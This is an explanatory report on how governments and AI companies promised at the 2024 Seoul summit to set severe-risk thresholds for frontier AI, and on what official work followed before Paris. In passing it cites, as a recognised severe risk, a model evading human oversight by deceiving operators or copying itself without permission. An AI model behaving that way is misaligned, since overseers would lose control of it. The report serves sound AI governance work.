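# What happened to severe-risk thresholds at the Paris and New Delhi AI summits

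## What is a risk threshold, and what are the AI summits?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer has to add safety measures or stop. The point may be a level of risk, an ability of the AI system, or the amount of computing used to build it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they would work to identify the points at which the risks of "frontier AI" become severe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they said they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

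Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and rocket launches have used risk thresholds for decades. One reason to set them in advance is that a company with a finished product has strong incentives to conclude that the product's risks are acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies that argument to AI companies deciding whether to start a large training run or release a model. It adds that thresholds have a drawback, because they also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk.

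### Four kinds of threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the four kinds of threshold below for a questionnaire to AI experts. It noted that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted definition. The right-hand column applies each kind to the danger that an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. The rules in that column are illustrations, and no government has adopted them.

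| Kind | What it refers to | A rule on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | Releasing the model must not raise the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon within a year by more than 0.01 percentage points. |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, usually paired with the safeguards then required | If the model can guide someone without specialist training through producing a dangerous pathogen, the company must block such help and protect the model from theft before releasing it. |
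| Training compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train the model | If training took more than 10^25 operations, the company must test what the model can contribute to biological weapons. |
| Red line | A capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place | No AI system may substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. |

The risk threshold is the only one of the four that refers to the harm itself. A regulator could therefore use it to compare dangers, for example by setting the same limit on expected deaths from engineered pathogens and from cyberattacks on hospitals. Checking compliance is harder, because someone has to estimate how many people want a biological weapon, how many of them would fail without the model, and how many would succeed with it. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use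 them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists, so neither has all the information. There have also been few incidents from which to calculate a rate.

A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold. A company can question the model, or run a trial in which one group of novices works with the model and another works without it. But capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who can access the model, how many of them have bad intentions, and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same knowledge of biology can therefore pose different risks.

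Training compute is an even less direct measure of risk. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can measure or forecast the compute before there is a model to test. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do in biology. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and as unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe.

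The red line in the table adapts one that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers. A company whose model reaches a capability threshold may go ahead if its safeguards are good enough, but one whose model reaches the red line may not, even with such safeguards.

A developer or regulator can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by using a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be forming the idea, acquiring the material, growing it in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. An analyst estimates how much an AI model of a given ability would help at each step, then sets the capability threshold at the ability where the total risk would pass the risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues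 observed in 2024 that companies that had set capability thresholds seemed to have considered mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so.

### Two numbers in use

The standard example of a numerical risk threshold comes from aviation. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. A "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The permitted probability is higher for less severe failures, at about one in ten million for "hazardous" ones and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

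The figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, and a large aircraft has many of them, so it is not a limit on crashes, though people often quote it as one. The regulation requires such failures to be "extremely improbable" and also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. The figure is guidance on what "extremely improbable" means, not strictly law, and the FAA regards a calculation that meets it as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

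The International Federation of Airworthiness has explained where the billion came from. Past accident records, on the premise that aircraft systems were behind a tenth of accidents, gave about four system-related accidents in every ten million flying hours. Since the aim was to improve on the past, the target became fewer than one in ten million. A typical large aircraft was then assumed to have 100 failure conditions capable of causing a fatal accident, and dividing the target among them gives the familiar figure:

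10^-7 per hour ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour

Only the four accidents came from the records. The size of the improvement was a choice, and the 100 was a round assumption.

Frontier AI has no comparable accident record, and the systems change from year to year. This was the main objection to copying the aviation approach at a 2025 meeting in Paris, where the UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought AI companies together with nuclear and aviation specialists. According to the OECD's account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants responded that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

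The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but the classification does not ban the model. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

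The figure is easy to apply but becomes outdated quickly. The Act directs the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, but the July 2026 text, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 51*, still has 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The threshold is less useful for identifying unusual models when so many exceed it.

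### "Severe", "intolerable" and how safe is safe enough

Governments used the word "severe" at Seoul, and it recurs in the debate. The ministers gave two examples of models that could pose severe risks: one that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission. They described severity "absent appropriate mitigations", meaning before counting any safeguards. A model can therefore pose a severe risk in this sense even if the product customers use is well protected.

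The word "intolerable" comes from a promise sixteen AI companies made at the Seoul summit. They agreed to define when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, as a UK government press release put it. For example, a model that could coach a novice through producing a pathogen poses a severe risk before any safeguards are applied. If the company can reliably prevent such coaching, the risk may be tolerable. If it cannot, the risk is intolerable, and the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

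Neither word comes with a number, and measurement alone could not provide one. Tests and statistics may show how likely a harm is and how many people it would kill, but people still have to decide how much of that likelihood to accept. Participants in the Paris discussion acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", and the OECD account adds that a precise probability can hide those judgements.

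Other industries vary widely in the risks they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. British nuclear regulators use two limits. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

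Whoever sets a limit for AI has to weigh possible harms against benefits such as new medicines, and the harms and benefits may fall on different people. They also have to consider the cost of safeguards and whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Maritime regulators dealt with part of this problem by adopting a ratio of benefit to deaths used in aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

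Even the scope of a rule involves such choices. The risk threshold in the table covers one year, but developing a biological weapon may take several, and the threshold would miss those cases. It also refers to an increase in the chance of an attack, so it needs a baseline. If the baseline is a world without AI, the first capable models use up most of the permitted increase. If it is a world that already contains competitors' models, each company can point to those models and say its own adds little risk.

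### The summit series

The Seoul pledge came out of a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. Each has had a different host and official name.

| Place and date | Host | Official name | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Declaration by governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statement, company commitments |
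| Paris, February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Statement by governments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Declaration by governments, company commitments |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The summits' names changed as their subjects changed. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* attributes these changes to the character of the hosts, with Britain focusing on extreme risks and India on development and inclusion. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

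The host has this influence partly because it chooses the themes and circulates a draft declaration. Officials from the other governments then negotiate over the wording. A government that dislikes a passage can ask the host to soften or remove it, and the host has a reason to agree because it generally wants many states to support the declaration. Each state then decides whether to endorse the final text.

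Attending a summit does not oblige a government to endorse anything. China took part in the ministers' meeting at Seoul but did not join the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Support can also vary between two texts from the same summit. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement a day later, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

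None of these declarations is legally binding. States ratify treaties to consent to be bound by international law, so "ratified", the word Singh and colleagues use for the Seoul Declaration, is inaccurate. The Seoul ministers' statement has no clause on ratification, entry into force or enforcement, and it uses verbs of intention: the ministers "recognize", "encourage", "aim" and "plan". The company commitments are voluntary too. A government that endorses a declaration and then does nothing may face criticism but breaks no law, and the next summit's host can leave the subject off the agenda.

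## What did governments and companies promise at Seoul in May 2024?

On 21 May 2024, companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to set severe-risk thresholds for their own models. The next day, ministers announced a plan to identify thresholds together with others. Both groups set the Paris summit as their deadline.

National leaders also met by video on 21 May, but they left thresholds to the ministers. In the Seoul Declaration, they only "note" the company promises. An annex covers cooperation between AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The version on the Australian Government website has nothing on thresholds either. The governments' pledge therefore appears only in the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

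### The wording of the ministers' statement

Thresholds come up in two places in the statement. In paragraph 1.2, the AI Seoul Summit ministers "acknowledge our role" in identifying the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigations. They share this role with companies, civil society, academia and "the international community". The paragraph doesn't set a deadline or describe any work to identify the thresholds.

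The ministers' thresholds cover the design and development of frontier AI as well as its deployment and use, so one could apply to a model that a company is still training. The ministers also listed what a risk assessment may consider, such as a model's capabilities, its foreseeable misuses and how well its safeguards withstand attack. The thresholds, however, concern risk before any safeguards, so anyone drafting a proposal would have had to decide how the thresholds and the assessment fit together.

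Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 give the statement's two examples of severe risk: help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight. The first covers help to "non-state actors", including help with the means of delivering a weapon, but not help to a government's own weapons programme. The second covers a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, meaning that it can deceive its operators or tends to do so. The statement does not mention cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, though the ministers did not present their two examples as a complete list.

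Near the end, in paragraph W3, the ministers "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The plan no longer mentions propensity, which matters for the evasion of oversight.

The first task could produce risk thresholds and the second capability thresholds, but the ministers did not say which kind they wanted or ask for a number. They also did not decide what a government would do about a model that passed a threshold.

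### What the verbs commit a state to

The ministers used different verbs for different subjects, and those on thresholds are among the weaker ones.

| Paragraph | Verb | Subject | What a state takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | "acknowledge our role" | Identifying thresholds | It accepts that the job is partly its own, but promises no action. |
| 1.3 and 1.4 | "recognize" | The two severe risks | It accepts a description of the danger. |
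| W3 | "plan to collaborate" | Identifying thresholds and defining capabilities | It intends to take part in joint work, which may or may not succeed. |
| W3 | "with the ambition of" | Proposals before Paris | It hopes for a result by a certain time. |
| W2 | "resolve to work together" | Future scientific reports on AI risk | It has decided to act. |
| 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3 | "are committed to" | Access to AI resources, AI education, advances in AI | It gives a political promise. |

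The word "committed" appears four times in the ministers' statement, each time under innovation or inclusivity rather than safety. This is limited evidence of what the ministers intended, because many officials edit such texts and some variation is accidental. Still, the ministers used stronger verbs for other topics than they did for safety.

Governments choose verbs carefully in non-binding texts like this one because courts consider the wording when deciding whether a document is a treaty. The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators who do not want to be bound to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and suggests "should", "intend to" or "expect to". Australian officials reserve "agree" for treaties and write "commitments" instead of "obligations" in non-binding texts, according to the foreign ministry's *Australia's Practice for Concluding Less-Than-Treaty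 Status Instruments*. By that convention, even "we are committed to" would not have bound anyone.

The pledge in W3 to work towards a future text is weak, and would be weak even if it said "agree" instead of "plan". *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) discusses a 2002 declaration on the South China Sea in which China and the Southeast Asian states "agree to work" towards a code of conduct. An arbitral tribunal later held that this language was not consistent with the creation of new obligations.

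The weight of the pledge is therefore political. According to the US guidance, a non-binding document can carry "significant moral or political weight". Governments often use such documents because they can settle them quickly. The pledge's political weight depends on others being able to tell whether a government has kept its promise, which is difficult if nobody knows who was supposed to do the work.

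### No one to do the work

Paragraph W3 of the ministers' statement does not assign the proposals to any institution, lead country or drafter. The ministers also set aside no money for them and set out no procedure for agreeing on a text.

The AI safety institutes were the obvious candidates to take charge, but paragraph 1.6 gives them other tasks: sharing best practices and testing datasets, and collaborating on guidelines for safety tests. The co-chairs, South Korea and Britain, received thanks for their efforts so far but no further duties. France, which would host the next summit, could also have taken charge. But French officials had told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that safety would be only one of five topics there, according to the center's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

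The same statement includes a project with much firmer arrangements, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The report had a lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an interim version had already appeared. The ministers looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. They could also have named someone to lead the drafting of threshold proposals, but did not.

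### How the British government described the pledge

The British government made the pledge sound firmer than it was. Its press release of 22 May, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not used the word "agree" or described the thresholds as shared, and they had aimed only to develop proposals for thresholds.

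Anyone can propose thresholds, and others may reject them, but shared thresholds would require 27 governments and the EU to accept the same limits. Forteau cites a maritime tribunal's finding that a joint statement referring to a future agreement shows that the states have not yet reached one. Governments were in much the same position after Seoul, as they had not yet agreed on thresholds.

The next paragraph of the press release accurately says that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, civil society and academia. But the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, repeated the stronger version in her quotation, promising that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

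Journalists mostly repeated the stronger version. The Independent reported that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as setting "red lines", although the article added that the statement "lacked specificity". The ministers had not proposed any limit that would apply regardless of safeguards.

Computer Weekly added to the confusion by shortening a quotation from Beth Barnes, founder of the AI testing organisation METR. In the UK government's press release on the company promises, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Barnes called for international agreement on the "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly left out the last three words, which turned a threshold that a company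 could pass with good enough safeguards into an absolute limit.

Freshfields was more careful, writing in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that states had "set the ambition" to develop shared thresholds. Other accounts gave the pledge little attention. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), the account of the ministers' meeting by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, leaves thresholds out. CSIS named the growing number of AI safety institutes and the plan to connect them as the summit's substantive outcomes. Britain seems to have valued the pledge more than some of its partners did, which may help explain why its account was the most ambitious.

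### Who signed

The signatories included most of the countries where companies were building frontier AI.

| Region | Signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, European Union |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
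| Americas | Canada, Chile, Mexico, United States |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

France, India and Switzerland, the hosts of the next three summits, all signed, so each had endorsed the work on thresholds before it had to set a summit agenda.

China is not on the list, although according to the British press release it had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and Britain looked forward to more. A threshold that the Chinese government had no part in setting would have been harder to apply to Chinese developers.

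### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The sixteen companies made more exact promises than the governments. Nine of the companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Every company's home government except Zhipu.ai's signed the ministers' statement the next day.

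In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework is a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. In it, the company has to set its thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The company also has to monitor how close its models are to a threshold.

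A company may continue with a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve this. The word "develop" means that a company might have to stop training a model, not just hold back its release. Donelan's summary, that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", omits the promise about development.

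Under a note at the end of the text, companies may define a threshold using "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or any other relevant risk factor, singly or together. A company may therefore choose a risk threshold, a capability threshold or a mixture. If one company set its limit at a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another set its limit at a certain probability of an attack, it would be hard to tell which was stricter. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for "interoperable" thresholds in his comment on the commitments, but the companies did not promise any.

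The note's one requirement is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This excludes a threshold so vague that no evidence could show a model had passed it. However, the companies kept the assessment for themselves, promising only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons. They can withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments. Bengio welcomed the voluntary commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

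| | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Governments, working with companies, civil society and academics | Each company, with input from "trusted actors" |
| What the threshold marks | The point where risk would be severe without safeguards | The point where severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated |
| What was due before Paris | Proposals for consideration | A published safety framework |
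| What follows if a model passes it | Not specified | More safeguards or, if these are not enough, no development or deployment |

The two promises were meant to support each other. The companies agreed to take input on their thresholds from their home governments, where appropriate, and to align them with relevant international agreements. Governments planned to draw on the companies' knowledge. But both had the same deadline, so a company could not wait for the governments' proposals before writing its own thresholds. Companies also had a clearer idea than governments of what they had to produce.

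Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to twenty companies, twelve of which had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Five tests of the governments' pledge

The ministers promised to try, so a government that tried and failed would not have broken its promise. The wording of paragraph W3 provides five tests for the separate question of whether governments achieved what they set out to do.

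1. Someone wrote proposals. A paper on how to go about choosing thresholds would not be enough. The proposals have to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, since the ministers planned to do both.
2. Governments wrote them, or at least put their names to them. Thresholds from a university or a company do not count, however good they are. A proposal from one government would count in part, because the plan was a joint one.
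3. Outside partners took part. The ministers listed the private sector, civil society and academia, so a text that officials had worked out with companies alone would fall short.
4. The proposals were ready before the summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.
5. Governments considered them there. This is the loosest of the five, because "for consideration in advance of" the summit could also mean that governments would discuss the proposals beforehand, and an earlier discussion should count too. They did not have to adopt anything. If ministers had debated a set of thresholds in Paris and rejected every one, they would still have passed this test.

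## What official work on thresholds followed before Paris?

In the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, public bodies collected opinions and evidence on thresholds but did not propose a point at which AI risk becomes severe. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came closest to taking up the pledge, although the ministers had not asked it to. It held a public consultation and helped run a survey of experts. The AI safety institutes agreed on principles for assessing risk, and an international panel of scientists reviewed what researchers knew.

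### The OECD's public consultation

The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, ending three weeks after its original deadline. The OECD's staff launched it on behalf of the three chairs of an expert group on the future of AI: Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. The announcement, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds" at the Seoul summit. The companies had made that commitment, but the countries' ministers had only planned to develop proposals. A disclaimer said the text did not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

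Anyone could answer the six open questions online, but only 45 people did. Schuett and colleagues analysed the answers and found that most of those who discussed compute thresholds, 26 people, wanted to combine them with other kinds, while three thought they were enough by themselves. Nineteen people suggested capability thresholds and 13 suggested risk thresholds, though one person commented that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine" the probability of harm. Another 14 suggested thresholds based on where a system is used and by how many people, which could cover a widely used model with unremarkable abilities.

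When asked how to choose specific thresholds, 12 people recommended expert assessment, 10 recommended scenario planning and 8 recommended consulting the public. Governments would still have had to apply these methods to arrive at a threshold. Three people named a specific red line, self-replication.

### The expert survey

The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford, invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. In all, 166 took part and 116 finished. The paper also lists 55 who did not finish, although the other two figures imply 50. About 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France.

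The questionnaire had 98 statements, all optional. Respondents rated each from -2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". The table gives the average score for some of the main statements, slightly reworded.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds. | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. | 1.54 |
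| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds. | 1.46 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds. | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. | 0.62 |
| A company should never deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold. | 0.00 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together. | -0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds. | -0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks. | -0.67 |
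| AI companies alone should set thresholds. | -1.43 |

Respondents rejected thresholds set by companies alone more strongly than any other statement in the survey. They also disliked having companies set thresholds for now and governments take over later (-1.03). The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were close to the option respondents liked least, while the ministers' plan for joint work was closer to the stakeholder panels they favoured.

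Respondents agreed that there should be a threshold above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and that different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, should have different thresholds (1.22). A single risk threshold scored -0.67, apparently because respondents objected to applying one limit to every harm.

Opinion was less clear on how many tiers there should be. Respondents supported a second, lower threshold below which risks are broadly acceptable (0.91). They also agreed that companies whose risks fall between the two thresholds should keep adding safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90), as British nuclear regulators require. But a statement proposing exactly two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks, scored only 0.02. The wording may explain part of the difference, and 9.3% of respondents answered "I don't know" to the two-tier statement.

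Asked whether thresholds should be numerical, 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement, though the average response leaned towards numbers. The statement did not distinguish between risk and capability thresholds, and a respondent could reasonably have wanted a number for a risk threshold and a description in words for a capability threshold.

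The ministers had left open what should happen when a model passes a threshold, and the experts' answers depended on the kind of threshold. If a model crossed a red line, they wanted the company to pause development and deployment (1.27). They supported a pause less strongly when a model passed a capability threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards (0.83). For risk thresholds, they strongly favoured further scrutiny before deployment (1.49) but were evenly balanced on an automatic ban. Schuett and colleagues say this is mainly because current methods for estimating risk are unreliable.

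Capability thresholds had a similar problem. Respondents agreed that they should exist (1.13), and agreed just as strongly that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities. Since a capability threshold usually pairs the two, respondents were endorsing thresholds without knowing which safeguards they should include.

### Where company respondents differed

Respondents from outside the private sector supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of 0.70, while those from the private sector were neutral, at -0.08. A government that has set a limit on risk cannot easily tell whether a company's capability thresholds are consistent with it unless someone has worked out how the two relate.

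Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They leaned slightly against using training compute to select models for further scrutiny (-0.17), which the others supported (0.79). Doubts about measurement may explain some of this, but private-sector respondents were less worried than the others about the limits of model testing (0.67 against 1.45). Their answers are also consistent with wanting to keep decisions inside the company.

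The comparison rests on few private-sector respondents, who made up 21.6% of the sample, or about 25 of the 116 people who finished. All five private-sector averages in the paper are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that even fewer answered these questions, perhaps 12. The confidence interval for the gap on deriving capability thresholds runs from 0.36 to 1.2, so the difference could be modest or very large.

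### Caveats and late publication

Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". They acknowledge that the sample was small and that the private and other sectors were not evenly represented. A more basic problem is that they never asked participants whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing AI. Presenting 98 statements about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and some participants questioned the idea in their written comments.

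Some statements were also ambiguous. Respondents agreed strongly that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47). The team meant that thresholds should be updated often, but some respondents may have taken it to mean that thresholds should survive technological change without an update. The results on who should set thresholds are more reliable because those statements were clear and drew strong reactions.

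Members of the team presented preliminary results to the OECD's expert group on 14 November 2024, and the OECD presented the survey again at a panel just before the Paris summit. Officials preparing for the summit could have learned the main findings, but Schuett and colleagues did not publish the full paper, with the scores and caveats, until 29 August 2025, more than six months after Paris.

The expert group reacted cautiously in November. According to the OECD (2024) meeting summary, participants wanted more thought about when thresholds are appropriate at all. They gave speed limits as an example of a threshold that makes sense, because danger rises substantially above a certain value. Some experts noted that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement.

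The group then discussed its work for 2025. One proposed project would have looked for red lines that were "technically achievable and politically feasible", and one expert called it particularly timely. But participants mostly favoured writing scenarios about AI's future capabilities and effects, which they considered the group's strength. The summary records no plan to turn the survey into proposals for ministers.

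### The AI safety institutes' joint statement

The AI safety institutes had the technical staff to draft thresholds and a new international network through which to do it. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had launched the network at the Seoul summit. Its first ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which had signed the ministers' statement. Before the network first met, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that its founding text did not define specific goals.

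That meeting took place in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the agenda covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including fraud and sexual abuse imagery. The network also reported on its first joint test, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages. This was a trial of testing methods and covered neither of the severe risks in the ministers' statement.

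The network's main text on risk was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), dated 20 November. In it, the members agreed that risk assessments should be:

1. actionable, so that the results can directly inform safeguards;
2. transparent about methods and results, with allowance for sensitive information;
3. comprehensive, covering many possible and existing harms;
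4. multistakeholder, drawing on companies, civil society, academics and governments;
5. iterative, with repeated assessments before and after deployment;
6. reproducible, so that independent evaluators can check the results.

The word "thresholds" appears once, under the first heading, where the institutes suggest that assessors could estimate risk against criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds". They add that assessors can define risk tolerance in advance and illustrate it with example scenarios. But the institutes set no tolerance level, give no example scenario, and do not mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or the evasion of human oversight.

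Each member also keeps the "flexibility" to conduct and adapt its own risk assessments and to weigh risks against benefits. Two institutes could therefore test the same model in the same way, get the same result and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. One case for this approach came from CSIS, which had argued that shared definitions would give countries a common scale on which each could choose a point to suit its own tolerance for risk. On that view, countries would agree on measurement first and might never need common limits. The ministers at Seoul had been more ambitious and wanted proposals for the thresholds themselves.

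The joint statement does not mention the ministers' pledge. Its opening cites the Bletchley Declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, work at the OECD and the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders' text on cooperation between institutes. It does not name the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is covered only by the phrase "other relevant initiatives". The omission may be accidental, but it suggests that the institutes did not regard the pledge as an instruction to them.

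Immediately afterwards, on 21 and 22 November, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference on the companies' safety frameworks for about 100 invited guests in the San Francisco Bay Area. The UK government described it as a forum where developers could exchange ideas on best practice as they refined those frameworks before Paris. The event supported the companies' promise, although Britain had promoted the ministers' pledge more than any other country.

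### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the ministers had looked forward to at Seoul, appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on it, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. China, which had not signed the ministers' statement, nominated Yi Zeng, who had called for interoperable thresholds after Seoul.

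In their key findings, the experts list questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help, including "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" Eight months after the pledge, the experts behind the most widely supported scientific review of AI safety still treated thresholds as an open research question. They did not recommend specific policies, so the review could not have supplied the missing proposals anyway.

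In the chapter on risk management, the experts consider risk tolerance and thresholds especially important for general-purpose AI because nobody can test a model for every possible capability. Developers have to concentrate on the capabilities most likely to cause more harm than they are willing to accept, so they need some idea of that limit. The experts note that AI companies often set this limit themselves, and that policymakers can help with guidance and restrictions.

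The experts describe capability thresholds as increasingly common among developers. One company had promised extra layers of defence once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also note that a major developer had already raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". They warn that neither capabilities nor training compute is a full measure of risk.

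The report comes closest to arguing for official thresholds when it compares AI with nuclear power. Some nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain events and keep it below a set limit. The experts see a key advantage in having "a publicly accountable body" decide what risk is acceptable, in a decision outsiders can see. They say this approach is not yet typical for AI because AI risks are much harder to quantify. The same difficulty affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a product is safe enough. In aviation and medical devices, the developer has to show that its product stays below the regulator's maximum risk, so the regulator has to choose that maximum first.

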